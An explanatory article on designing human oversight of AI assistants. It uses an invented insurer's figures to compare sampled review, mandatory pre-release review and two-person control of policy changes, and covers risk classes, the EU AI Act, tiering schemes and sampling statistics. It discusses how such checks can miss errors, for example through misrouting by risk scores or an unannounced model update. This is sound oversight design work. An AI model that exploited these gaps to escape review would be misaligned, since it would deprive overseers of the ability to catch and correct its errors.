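# Human oversight of AI assistants: sampled review, mandatory review before external communication, and dual control over policy changes

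## The assistant, its outputs and the three kinds of human control

Human oversight of an AI assistant is the work people do to find the assistant's errors and to stop or repair them. An AI assistant is a language-model system that answers questions, drafts messages or sends them for an organisation. A large insurer may get thousands of outputs a day from one, far more than its staff could read carefully. The organisation therefore has to decide which outputs people check, when they check them, and who may change the documents and settings that shape the outputs. People can review a sample of the outputs, or every output of a certain kind before it leaves the organisation. The organisation can also require two people to approve any change to the documents or settings.

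In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, the organisation has to name its overseers and train them. Under this definition, effectiveness depends on how much rarer or milder harms become, which a count of completed checks does not measure. Gaube and colleagues also warn that bad design can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

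### One question on its way to a customer

A customer of a hypothetical insurer writes that a pipe burst while she was away for six weeks, and asks whether her home policy covers the damage. The retrieval step of the insurer's assistant searches its corpus, a set of approved documents, and returns the passages that best match the question, including a clause on empty homes. A language model then drafts a reply from the question and those passages.

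Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Assurance* that its two steps can fail separately. Suppose the current policy covers a home left empty for up to 30 days, but last year's wording, still in the corpus, allowed 60. If retrieval returns the old clause, the model will summarize the wrong document faithfully and wrongly tell the customer that she is covered. Retrieval may also return the right clause and the model may add an exception that isn't in it. The reply will sound fluent and confident in both cases, and even a correct reply doesn't prove that retrieval worked. A reviewer who sees only the draft can judge it little better than the customer can, which is a good reason to show reviewers the retrieved passages too.

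Real systems usually have more steps than this. Badagi and colleagues at the software consultancy Thoughtworks describe a system that checks a query for safety, classifies what the user wants, rewrites the query, drafts a response and formats it. Each step is a separate call to a model with its own written instructions, and each can go wrong.

Another program gives the draft a risk score before release and compares it with a threshold. Drafts that score below the threshold go straight to the customer, and the rest wait in a queue until a person approves, corrects or rejects them. Badagi and colleagues describe the same arrangement with a confidence score, so low-scoring drafts go to a person. Because the score is itself a machine's estimate, a tidy reply based on last year's clause may show no sign of risk and reach the customer without review.

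### The output and the policy behind it

Suppose instead that the draft reaches the queue and the reviewer spots the mistake. She corrects the answer and sends it to the customer, but the old clause is still in the corpus and could cause the same error for the next customer with an empty house. To prevent that, somebody has to remove the old wording and publish the change, which means making the new or changed documents available to the live assistant.

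People can act on a single output or on the policy behind thousands of outputs. A policy change is any change to the corpus, thresholds, standing instructions or routing rules that affects many later outputs. Gaube and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. In real-time oversight, people halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs. In their example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch the system's behaviour over many cases and then retrain it, redesign it or change the work around it. Gaube and colleagues also add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. One person can hold roles in several layers, and a reviewer who keeps seeing the same error can report it to the people who can fix its cause.

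Acting on policy affects far more replies. Deleting the old clause corrects every future reply on empty homes, but a wrong clause uploaded at nine in the morning may be in dozens of replies by noon, without any reviewer making a new mistake. Changes to standing instructions have equally wide effects. Badagi and colleagues note that a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour across the whole range of inputs, and they want each change tested separately before release, as a change to program code would be.

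### Sampled review, mandatory review and dual control

In **sampled review**, people check a chosen fraction of outputs, usually after release, to learn how often the assistant errs. If the insurer reads one reply in fifty, it will correct the errors it finds, but the other forty-nine replies stand as sent. The insurer mainly gains an estimate of the error rate and some idea of what the errors look like, which it can use to change the policy. Badagi and colleagues recommend sampling from all outputs, whatever their automated scores, to catch kinds of failure that the automated tests do not yet cover. The low-scoring reply about the burst pipe is an example. The method comes from factory inspection. Dodge and Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out its statistics in the late 1920s, and the US military later used it on bullets because testing every bullet would have left none to ship,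 according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*

**Mandatory review** means that the organisation releases no output in a given risk class until a person has approved it. A risk class is a group of outputs that get the same kind of review because their errors would do similar harm. The threshold in the insurer's system is a form of mandatory review too, since it puts every output that scores high enough into a class that a person must approve. Moving the threshold counts as a policy change because a small increase can release hundreds of drafts that a person would otherwise have read. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), an industry body's guidance for firms that build AI applications, calls for checkpoints at which people review and approve high-impact outputs or changes before release.

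The older model for mandatory review is supervisory approval. In American securities firms, for example, a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) had to approve each item of advertising and sales literature before the firm used it. Under FINRA's *Notice To Members 95-74*, from 1995, the principal could no longer delegate this task. Under the amendments in FINRA's *Notice to Members 03-38*, from 2003, firms no longer needed prior approval for material that went only to institutional investors.

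Under **dual control**, a change takes effect only when two authorised people have each approved it. At the insurer this would apply to policy changes, so the employee who uploads a new policy wording could not publish it alone. The *dual authorization* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires each of the two people to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. A manager who cannot tell one policy wording from another would not qualify. Even two competent people can approve a faulty change if one simply trusts the other. NIST's control text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, presents dual control as a protection against insiders and advises organisations to rotate the duty to make collusion harder. It also advises them to consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public safety needs an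 immediate response.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons rests on the same principle. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes a US Air Force statement that the rule's purpose is to ensure that no lone individual can perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. The principle also applies in banking. *Internal Routine and Controls* (FDIC, 2004), part of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, gives two reasons for involving more than one person in a transaction: one person's work serves as proof of another's accuracy, and fraud becomes much less likely.

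None of the three controls makes the others unnecessary. Badagi and colleagues describe a case in which the company hosting the underlying model updates it without notice. A travel assistant that had reliably followed an instruction to recommend non-stop flights first then began to ignore it occasionally. Dual control did not apply because nobody inside the organisation had proposed a change. A reviewer reading one reply at a time might also miss the pattern, but regular sampling or automated testing has a fair chance of revealing it.

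### Filters, complaints and user approvals

Several other arrangements look like human control of the assistant and do a different job.

An automated filter blocks or alters text without any person reading it. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance on acceptable use includes these filters as runtime controls that keep high-risk or ambiguous interactions from reaching the model. A filter can check every item with almost no delay, which no staff of reviewers could do. But it can only act on the features its designers chose, so it is unlikely to catch an out-of-date number of days in an otherwise ordinary sentence. The risk score belongs with the filters, because human review begins only when somebody opens the queue.

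Escalation at the customer's request, the familiar "let me speak to a person", depends on the customer suspecting that something is wrong. The woman with the burst pipe has just read that she has cover. She has no reason to complain, and she will probably find out only when the insurer refuses her claim. In the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance, user feedback and appeals supplement internal oversight, and that seems the right place for them. (Badagi and colleagues use "escalation" for something else, the routing of a failure from automated detection to a human reviewer inside the organisation.)

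An agent is an assistant that can act through other software, for instance by booking a flight or sending a payment. Many agents ask for the user's approval before they act. The user checks whether the action suits her. She may never have seen the organisation's rules, and the organisation has not given her the job of enforcing them. Her approval is therefore not oversight as Gaube and colleagues define it, because their definition requires an explicit assignment. A claims handler's approval is mandatory review if the insurer has trained her to check each drafted reply against the policy wording and no reply can be sent without her approval.

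### Before release and after it

Review before release can stop an error that later review can only correct. How much a correction helps depends on what has happened in the meantime. If the insurer tells a customer on Monday that her burst pipe is covered and writes again on Tuesday to say that it is not, she may be annoyed but no worse off. If she hired a builder on Monday afternoon, the second letter comes too late to prevent that expense, and the insurer may have to either dispute the matter with her or pay a claim that the policy does not cover.

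The factory comparison is slightly misleading because bullets wait in their lot while inspectors test the sample, and the result decides whether the whole lot ships. An assistant that answers immediately holds nothing back for inspection. By the time a reviewer opens Tuesday's sample on Wednesday morning, staff and customers have already acted on Tuesday's answers, so the review can prevent errors only in later answers. An organisation decides separately how much to check and when to check it, so it could also draw its sample before release. It would then stop the errors that reviewers found in the sample and release everything else unread.

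Holding outputs for review delays the correct ones too. If 2 per cent of replies are wrong, 98 customers in every hundred wait for a review when there is nothing to correct. An afternoon's delay hardly matters for a notice about next year's premiums, but it would make the assistant close to useless for a claims handler with a caller on the line.

Policy changes can also be controlled before or after they take effect. Dual control applies before a change is published. Once a bad change is live, the remedy is rollback, which returns the assistant to an earlier approved version. Rollback corrects future replies but does not change those already sent.

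### The insurer's figures

All of the insurer's figures are invented, using round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The assistant produces 10,000 outputs a day in three risk classes, and 2 per cent of the outputs in each class are wrong.

| Class | Output | Number a day | Harm per error | Cost of one review | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Look-ups for the insurer's own staff | 8,000 | $5 | $2 | 160 |
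| B | Individual replies to customers about cover or money | 1,980 | $400 | $2 | 39.6 |
| C | Notices, each to 5,000 customers | 20 | $25,000 | $60 | 0.4 |

The reply about the burst pipe belongs to class B. In class C, the harm is the total across everyone who receives one erroneous notice. It comes to $5 per customer, the same as a single wrong look-up, so the total is larger only because the notice reaches many customers. An expected 0.4 errors a day means about two wrong notices in five days.

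Without review, the expected harm is $800 a day in class A, $15,840 in class B and $10,000 in class C, a total of $26,640. Class A accounts for four in five errors but only about 3 per cent of the harm. An insurer that tried to catch as many errors as possible would therefore assign most of its reviewers to class A, where they could prevent little of the harm.

Reviewer sensitivity, the share of erroneous items that a reviewer finds and corrects, is also assumed rather than measured, and is set at 0.6. If people reviewed every class B reply before release, they would stop about 24 of the day's roughly 40 errors and approve the other 16, which would reach customers.

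The 2 per cent is an average, and the daily totals don't show how the errors cluster. An old clause in the corpus can cause errors in reply after reply about homes left empty for between 30 and 60 days, all in the same direction, until somebody removes the clause.

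## Sorting outputs into risk classes

The harm figures in the insurer's table largely decide who should read what, so the insurer needs some way of arriving at them.

Six factors matter. One is the error rate, meaning how often the assistant gets this kind of output wrong. The other five determine how much harm an error does: how severe it is for someone who acts on it, how many people receive it, how likely they are to rely on it, whether anyone would notice the mistake, and whether the insurer could still reverse the consequences. A rough way to combine those five is

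*h = v × n × r × u*

where *h* is the expected harm of one error, *v* the loss to a person who acts on it, *n* the number of people who receive it, *r* the chance that a recipient acts on it, and *u* the chance that nobody notices and reverses it in time. Suppose a wrong reply about cover costs a customer $1,000 if she acts on it, half of all customers do, and in 80 per cent of those cases the correction comes too late. Then *h* is $1,000 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or $400. A clerk who knows home insurance will catch many wrong look-ups, so *u* is much smaller in class A.

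Multiplying the factors gives only a guide, because they tend to be correlated. A reply that shows no sign of a mistake is also the one a customer is most likely to trust.

### A whole use or a single output

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, also sorts by risk, but it classifies whole systems rather than individual outputs. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, a system is *high-risk* if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The provider (roughly, the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market) specifies that purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change the purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding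 a human reviewer. *Article 6*, as published by the European Commission, exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people.

A small difference in purpose can change a system's risk class. In the European Commission's examples from public health, a system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for a screening is high-risk, while one that only identifies people who need preventive care ordinarily is not. For insurers, the law firm William Fry lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, and adds that one high-risk function makes the whole system high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about home policies would probably fall outside that category. If its provider extended its purpose to pricing health insurance, its answers about home policies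 would also become outputs of a high-risk system.

That legal class determines which duties apply, but neither the class nor the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, specifies which of today's 10,000 outputs a person should read. *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, or identify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to implement. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

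They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe the division of responsibility between provider and deployer here as asymmetric. Article 14 does not specify what share of outputs must be reviewed. It requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

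The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products.

### When a review pays for itself

For single outputs, a simple calculation gets surprisingly far. Let *p* be the error rate, *s* the reviewer sensitivity and *c* the cost of one review. A review before release prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer catches it, so on average it prevents *p × s × h*. Reviewing every item in the class is worthwhile when

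*p × s × h > c*

and the break-even error rate is therefore *c / (s × h)*. For class A this is $2 / (0.6 × $5), about 67 per cent. For class B it is $2 / (0.6 × $400), or 0.83 per cent.

| Class | Harm prevented per review, at 2% errors | Cost of one review | Break-even error rate | Daily gain or loss from reviewing every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.06 | $2 | 67% | −$15,520 |
| B | $4.80 | $2 | 0.83% | +$5,544 |
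| C | $300 | $60 | 0.40% | +$4,800 |

With no review, errors cost $26,640 a day. If people review classes B and C, the remaining harm and the reviewers' time together cost $16,296. If they also review class A, the total rises to $31,816, which is worse than having no reviewers. Reviewing class A would not be worthwhile even with a perfect reviewer, who would prevent ten cents of harm for every $2 spent.

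In class B, at a 2 per cent error rate, review saves more than it costs as long as people catch more than a quarter of the errors. The result is much more sensitive to reviewers spoiling correct drafts, which the rule assumes never happens. Because 98 per cent of drafts are correct, the whole gain would disappear if reviewers introduced a $400 error into just 0.7 per cent of those. The rule also leaves out the cost of delay, which the insurer should add to *c*.

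### Checking everything or nothing

The statistician W. Edwards Deming stated the factory version of this rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Under his rule, a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is larger than the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of letting a defective one into production. If the share is smaller, it should inspect none. Deming's version has no term for reviewer sensitivity because it assumes that inspection finds every defect.

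His rule seems to leave no place for a sample, and the algebra shows why. Suppose people check a fraction *f* of a class. The average cost per item, counting both reviews and remaining harm, is

*p × h + f × (c − p × s × h)*

The cost is linear in *f*, so each additional review lowers it if the bracket is negative and raises it if the bracket is positive. The insurer should therefore check every reply in the first case and none in the second. Checking one reply in fifty is as cheap as any other option only at break-even, where every fraction costs the same.

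But this holds only if the insurer knows *p* and *p* is stable. Deming applied the rule where all lots fell below break-even or all lay above it. The insurer can't assume this of an assistant, whose error rate can jump when somebody uploads an old clause or a supplier updates the model. Suppose the insurer knows only that the rate in class B is either 0.2 or 2 per cent. If it reviews everything and the true rate is 0.2 per cent, it wastes about $3,010 a day. If it reviews nothing and the true rate is 2 per cent, it forgoes $5,544 a day. A sample is worth its cost because it shows which rate is true. Sampling statistics determine how many outputs the insurer needs to read for this.

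### Harms without an agreed price

This approach requires a dollar figure for harm, but for many harms people don't agree on one. For example, an assistant might wrongly tell a family with a newborn that their insurer will not pay for temporary housing. One could reasonably argue that any figure for that harm would be made up and would favour whoever chose it.

An insurer that declines to put a dollar figure on errors still makes the trade-off. If it leaves a class with a 2 per cent error rate unread when a review would cost $2, it is acting as if the average error cost less than about $167. It may be better to state that figure openly so that people can dispute it.

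A more serious difficulty is that the insurer pays for the review while the customer bears most of the harm. If a wrong reply costs the customer $400 and the insurer only $100 in complaints and disputes, an insurer that counts only its own losses will put the break-even rate at 3.3 per cent and stop reviewing class B. The error is in the value of *h*, which has to include the harm to the customer.

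Where health or legal rights are at stake, it seems safer to use the rule only to add outputs to mandatory review, and not to remove them because the harm has a low price. The EU AI Act does something similar for whole systems by listing uses that could threaten health, safety or fundamental rights and attaching duties to them without pricing the harm. The objection is much weaker for refunds, delays and ordinary inconvenience, which make up a large part of an insurer's correspondence.

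### Three published schemes

Several authors have proposed tiers that do not use prices. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) rates a system's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sorts the tasks of AI agents that write software for banks and other regulated firms. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) routes individual decisions by the state of the system's reasoning and the stakes of the case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts whole deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share, so all of the insurer's outputs would fall in one tier.

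| Scheme | What decides the tier | Lightest treatment | Strictest treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Influence and consequence, each low, medium or high | The system acts and people monitor it | A person decides and the system only advises | Three illustrative scenarios |
| Kang | Regulatory impact, closeness to the customer, reversibility, sensitivity of data | Automatic release with monitoring | A person approves the plan and later the release | Invented tasks and a productivity model |
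| Seck | Whether the reasoning survived automated challenge, and the stakes | Automatic release | The decision waits for a person | Eleven test cases |

Class C is a good test of the grid of influence and consequence. A wrong notice costs each customer only $5, so a manager might rate the consequence as low, but the influence is high because customers have little else to go on. The grid combines these ratings into "medium" risk, which falls under two different recommendations. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend prior human approval for medium to medium-high risk, and monitoring alone for low to medium risk. They break consequence down into severity, probability and detectability, but leave out the number of people affected, which is the whole reason class C matters. They also place credit approval under prior human approval in one passage and under the strictest treatment in a worked example.

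Kang's rules are exact enough to run as a program, which makes their faults easier to find. The program tests conditions in a fixed order. Code for a function the regulator calls strategic, such as credit approval, goes to tier 1, the strictest. Other code that directly affects customers goes to tier 2, as does code that affects them indirectly and either involves personal data or is irreversible. Only then does the program check the confidence level of its information and send doubtful tasks to tier 1. Any remaining code that a strategic function directly depends on also goes to tier 1, and most of the rest goes to tier 3.

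Because the tier 2 rules apply before the confidence test, a doubtful customer-facing task goes to tier 2, while an equally doubtful internal task goes to tier 1, where oversight is stricter. Bringing a task closer to the customer can therefore reduce its oversight, although Kang claims that raising a risk factor never does. Moving the confidence test ahead of the tier 2 rules would correct this case, and the test for dependence on strategic functions needs the same move. The productivity model's central estimate, that the scheme preserves 91 per cent of coding speed, is a weighted average of assumed speeds and assumed shares of work, so it cannot confirm those assumptions.

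Seck's scheme sorts decisions into four tiers. "Auto" and "spot-check" decisions proceed, though a tenth of the spot-check decisions also go to a sampling queue. "Gate" and "hold" decisions wait for a person. Seck tried the scheme on eleven appeals against a health insurer's refusal to authorise treatment. Seck reports ten correct decisions, but only nine are marked correct in the paper's results table. The system sent both wrong decisions to gate, so neither would have taken effect without a person's approval.

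That is encouraging, but seven of the eleven cases in the table were left waiting for human review. A router that chose seven cases at random would have included both errors 38 per cent of the time. Seck also picked the cases to expose particular kinds of failure, and nobody tested whether a human reviewer would have corrected the two errors. Still, measuring how many errors a system releases without warning is a good idea, and a larger trial could use the same measure.

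### What a risk score achieved in breast screening

A score can split a class into parts with different error rates, which can work better than reviewing all of the class or none of it. Suppose the insurer's score picks out 400 class B replies a day, of which 8 per cent are wrong. These contain 32 of the day's 39.6 errors, so the error rate among the other 1,580 falls to about 0.48 per cent, which is below break-even. Reviewing only the 400 yields a net gain of $6,880 a day, compared with $5,544 for reviewing the whole class. More errors reach customers, about 20 a day instead of 16, but the reviewers' time saved is worth more than the additional harm.

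The best evidence on whether a real score can sort this well comes from medicine. MASAI, a randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, enrolled more than 105,000 women from 2021 to 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard there. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

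Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reported 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 against 109,692). Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. The false-positive rates were nearly the same, at 1.5 per cent with AI and 1.4 per cent without.

The lighter reading could find more cancers and still be unsafe if the single readers missed dangerous ones, so the trial followed the women for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1. But an increase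 of more than a fifth, the limit the researchers had set in advance, is unlikely.

The trial shows that using a machine's score to allocate human attention can save nearly half of it without measurable harm. This is some evidence against the view that uneven review is inherently negligent. The trial is less relevant to text assistants than the numbers might suggest. A radiologist read every scan, so the result doesn't support releasing low-scoring replies unread. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the effect of routing can't be separated from the effect of the marks.

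The task was also unusually well suited to scoring, because mammography software looks for one kind of disease and hospitals eventually learn about most of the cancers it missed. The insurer's replies can be wrong in many ways, and it may never hear about the errors. The most useful part of MASAI for the insurer is probably its method. The insurer could assign replies at random to full review or to routing by score, then count the errors that come to light in later claims.

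### Hard cases

A clerk looks up the limit for empty homes and pastes the assistant's answer into an email to the customer. The answer was a class A output with a harm of $5, but it is now being used as a class B reply. If clerks paste 5 per cent of their look-ups, they send 400 such answers a day. Eight of them will be wrong, with a total expected harm of $3,200, four times the insurer's original figure for all of class A.

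Reviewing all 8,000 look-ups would still waste money unless clerks pasted more than about 41 per cent of them. It makes more sense to apply the class when text leaves the organisation, so that the email needs approval whoever or whatever wrote it. An untrained clerk's own glance shouldn't count as approval. The European Commission's draft guidelines similarly treat linked systems as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

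Suppose the assistant ends every reply with the wrong opening hours for the insurer's telephone line, and each error causes ten cents' worth of annoyance. Reviewing any single reply would not be worthwhile, since the check would cost $2 and prevent at most ten cents of harm. Over a million replies, however, the harm adds up to $100,000.

The cost rule fails here because it treats errors with a single cause as separate events. A $60 check of the closing text before publication would have been well worth the money. An organisation should therefore class shared text by its total reach and an individual reply by the harm that reply could do. At 10,000 outputs a day, the insurer would take 100 days to produce a million, so even occasional review of finished replies should prevent most of the damage.

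A router that sorts questions by sender can put a dangerous one in class A, the low-risk class. For example, a customer with a burst pipe mentions on the phone that she smells gas, and the clerk asks the assistant whether the emergency visit can wait until morning. The router puts the question in class A because it came from a member of staff.

A class's average harm can be low even if it includes a rare question where a wrong answer would be very harmful. Suppose one question involving gas, fire or injury arrives each day, and a wrong answer does $1 million of harm. Spread over 8,000 look-ups, this raises the average harm of an error in class A from $5 to about $130, which is still below the $167 at which reviewing everything would pay. If a fixed rule took every mention of gas, fire or injury out of class A, a $2 review of that one question would prevent $12,000 of expected harm. The reviewer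 would have to answer within seconds, or the assistant should direct the clerk to the emergency procedure instead. Fixed rules on subject matter are crude, but they don't depend on the assistant detecting that it may be wrong.

Rules will miss some cases too. Kang admits that wrong information held with confidence will send a task to the wrong tier. Defaulting to stricter treatment when the classification is uncertain does not help with these cases, because they don't register as uncertain. Misrouting also adds to the errors that reviewers miss. In the earlier example, the score sent 81 per cent of class B's errors to the queue and reviewers caught 60 per cent of those, so together they stopped only 48 per cent. The other 19 per cent never reached the queue, so more careful review there cannot find them, and somebody has to read replies that the router classified as safe.

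## Sampled review and what a sample can show

Suppose the insurer reviews 160 of the 8,000 class A look-ups each day, or 2 per cent. About three of these will be wrong, and reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.6 will correct about two. The other 158 errors that day will go uncorrected. The review costs $320 a day and prevents less than $10 of harm.

The $320 buys information about the 7,840 look-ups that nobody read, provided that the insurer draws the 160 at random. In ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care?*, Anshuman Singh, head of the outsourcing firm HGS UK, says that traditional contact centres audit only 1 to 3 per cent of interactions. At those rates, even auditors who never miss an error would leave 97 to 99 per cent of errors uncorrected.

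### Ruling out an error rate

Suppose a share *p* of outputs is wrong and the reviewer catches every error she reads. A randomly drawn output is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5 per cent, a clean sample would be a surprise at an error rate of *p* or worse, and the insurer can rule out such rates with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

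*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)*

The insurer needs 598 clean items to rule out an error rate of 0.5 per cent. A shortcut called the rule of three puts *n* at roughly 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, *n* clean items put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate.

Reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer recognises a wrong item with probability *s* (the reviewer's sensitivity), the chance that a drawn item is both wrong and recognised is *p × s*, which replaces *p* in the formula. At a sensitivity of 0.6, the required sample increases from 598 items to 998.

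| Error rate to rule out | Clean items, perfect reviewer | Clean items, sensitivity 0.6 | Days of reading at 160 a day, sensitivity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 249 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,928 | 313 |

These figures hardly depend on the size of the class, so the insurer would also need about 598 clean items for a class of 8 million. This makes small classes slow to check. Class C produces only 20 notices a day, so reaching 598 would take 30 days even if somebody read every one. The figures also hold only if the sample contains no errors. If a perfect reviewer finds one, ruling out an error rate of 0.5 per cent takes about 950 items instead of 598.

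Class A won't produce a clean sample for long at an error rate of 2 per cent, so there the insurer would rather estimate the rate. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026), a design for a digital library of Indonesian culture, uses the standard formula for the sample size:

*n ≥ z² × p(1 − p) / ε²*

Here *ε* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. To estimate a rate of about 2 per cent to within one percentage point, the insurer must read 753 look-ups, which takes five days. Halving the margin quadruples the sample to 3,012 look-ups, which take 19 days to read.

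A single day's sample measures the error rate much less precisely than managers may expect. Suppose reviewers find three errors in 160 look-ups. The simple formula puts the error rate between −0.2 and 4.0 per cent, although a rate can't be negative. The Indonesian design uses the Wilson interval, which works better for small counts and gives 0.6 to 5.4 per cent. Two errors on Monday and five on Tuesday are therefore no evidence that anything has changed. Both intervals also cover only the errors that reviewers recognise. If they recognise 60 per cent of errors, a true rate of 2 per cent will appear as 1.2 per cent, and the insurer has to divide by 0.6 to recover the true rate.

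### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. A reviewer who picks whatever catches her eye may find more errors, but nobody can calculate an error rate from what she finds. Drawing outputs singly, as the insurer does, also matters because answers in one conversation tend to be right or wrong together. Reading 16 whole conversations of ten answers each is easier than reading 160 scattered answers, but if the correlation between answers in the same conversation is 0.3, the 160 answers in those conversations carry only as much information as 43 independent ones.

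Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups, or strata, and draws at random from each. The insurer might make each topic a stratum, so that no topic goes unread for a month by chance. Risk-weighted sampling gives the outputs that look most dangerous a higher chance of selection. The Indonesian design does this for low-confidence decisions and sensitive categories.

Treating a sample chosen by model confidence as a simple random sample can give a misleading estimate of overall accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that models' confidence is often miscalibrated, and that auditors who concentrate on low-confidence outputs will see too few confident errors. It recommends using confidence to guide the sampling, then calculating overall accuracy from the sampling design and the size of each stratum.

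Suppose software marks 800 of the day's 8,000 look-ups as doubtful. Of these, 11 per cent are wrong, against 1 per cent of the other 7,200. Over ten days the insurer reads 1,000 doubtful look-ups and 600 others, and perfect reviewers find 110 errors in the doubtful group and 6 in the rest. The error rate in the sample is 7.25 per cent (116 of 1,600 look-ups), over three times the true rate of 2 per cent.

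To correct this, the insurer weights each error by the inverse of its chance of selection. It read one in 8 of the 8,000 doubtful look-ups and found 110 errors, each of which counts as 8. It read one in 120 of the other 72,000 and found 6 errors, each of which counts as 120. The estimate is 110 × 8 + 6 × 120, or 1,600 errors in 80,000 look-ups, which gives the correct rate of 2 per cent.

All four designs below use 1,600 readings over the ten days.

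| Design | Doubtful items read | Other items read | Errors found | Margin on the overall rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 160 | about 1,440 | 32 | ±0.69 |
| Stratified, in proportion to size | 160 | 1,440 | 32 | ±0.67 |
| Stratified, for the most precise estimate | 414 | 1,186 | 57 | ±0.59 |
| Strongly risk-weighted | 1,000 | 600 | 116 | ±0.74 |

Strong risk-weighting finds the most errors but gives the least precise estimate of the error rate, because so much of the estimate depends on six errors found in the larger group. Finding two more there would change the estimate by 0.3 points. The best design depends on whether the insurer wants examples to learn from or a figure to report. Reading only doubtful items would be a mistake for either purpose, because it would provide no information about the other group, which contains 72 of the day's 160 errors.

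### Acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling, the factory method mentioned earlier, provides a rule for deciding what to do based on a sample, which an estimate alone does not. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* describes a plan as a pair of numbers, *n* and *c*. Inspectors check *n* items from a lot and reject the lot if more than *c*, the acceptance number, are defective.

Let each day's class A look-ups be a lot, with *n* = 160 and *c* = 6. The chance that a day passes depends on its true error rate, and a graph of one against the other is the plan's operating characteristic curve. Each point on it is the binomial probability of finding *c* errors or fewer:

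*P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c*

Imperfect reviewers flatten the curve, because *p × s* again replaces *p*.

| True error rate that day | Chance of passing, perfect reviewers | Chance of passing, sensitivity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 54% | 91% |
| 6% | 15% | 65% |
| 8% | 2.5% | 35% |

The plan rarely raises a false alarm on an ordinary day. But because real reviewers miss some errors, it also raises no alarm on nine days in ten when the error rate has doubled. An insurer that copied a factory's plan without allowing for missed errors would greatly overestimate its protection.

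One method NIST describes is to choose two points on the curve and solve for the plan that passes through them. This can settle the earlier question of whether the error rate in class B is 0.2 or 2 per cent. Suppose the insurer wants at least a 95 per cent chance of passing if the rate is 0.2 per cent, and at most a 5 per cent chance if it is 2 per cent. At a sensitivity of 0.6, the smallest plan that meets both conditions has about 525 readings and an acceptance number of 2. It costs about $1,050 once, whereas the wrong policy costs $3,010 or $5,544 a day. Telling 0.7 per cent from 1 per cent would take nearly 17,000 readings, but both rates are so close to break-even that the wrong choice would cost less than $800 a day.

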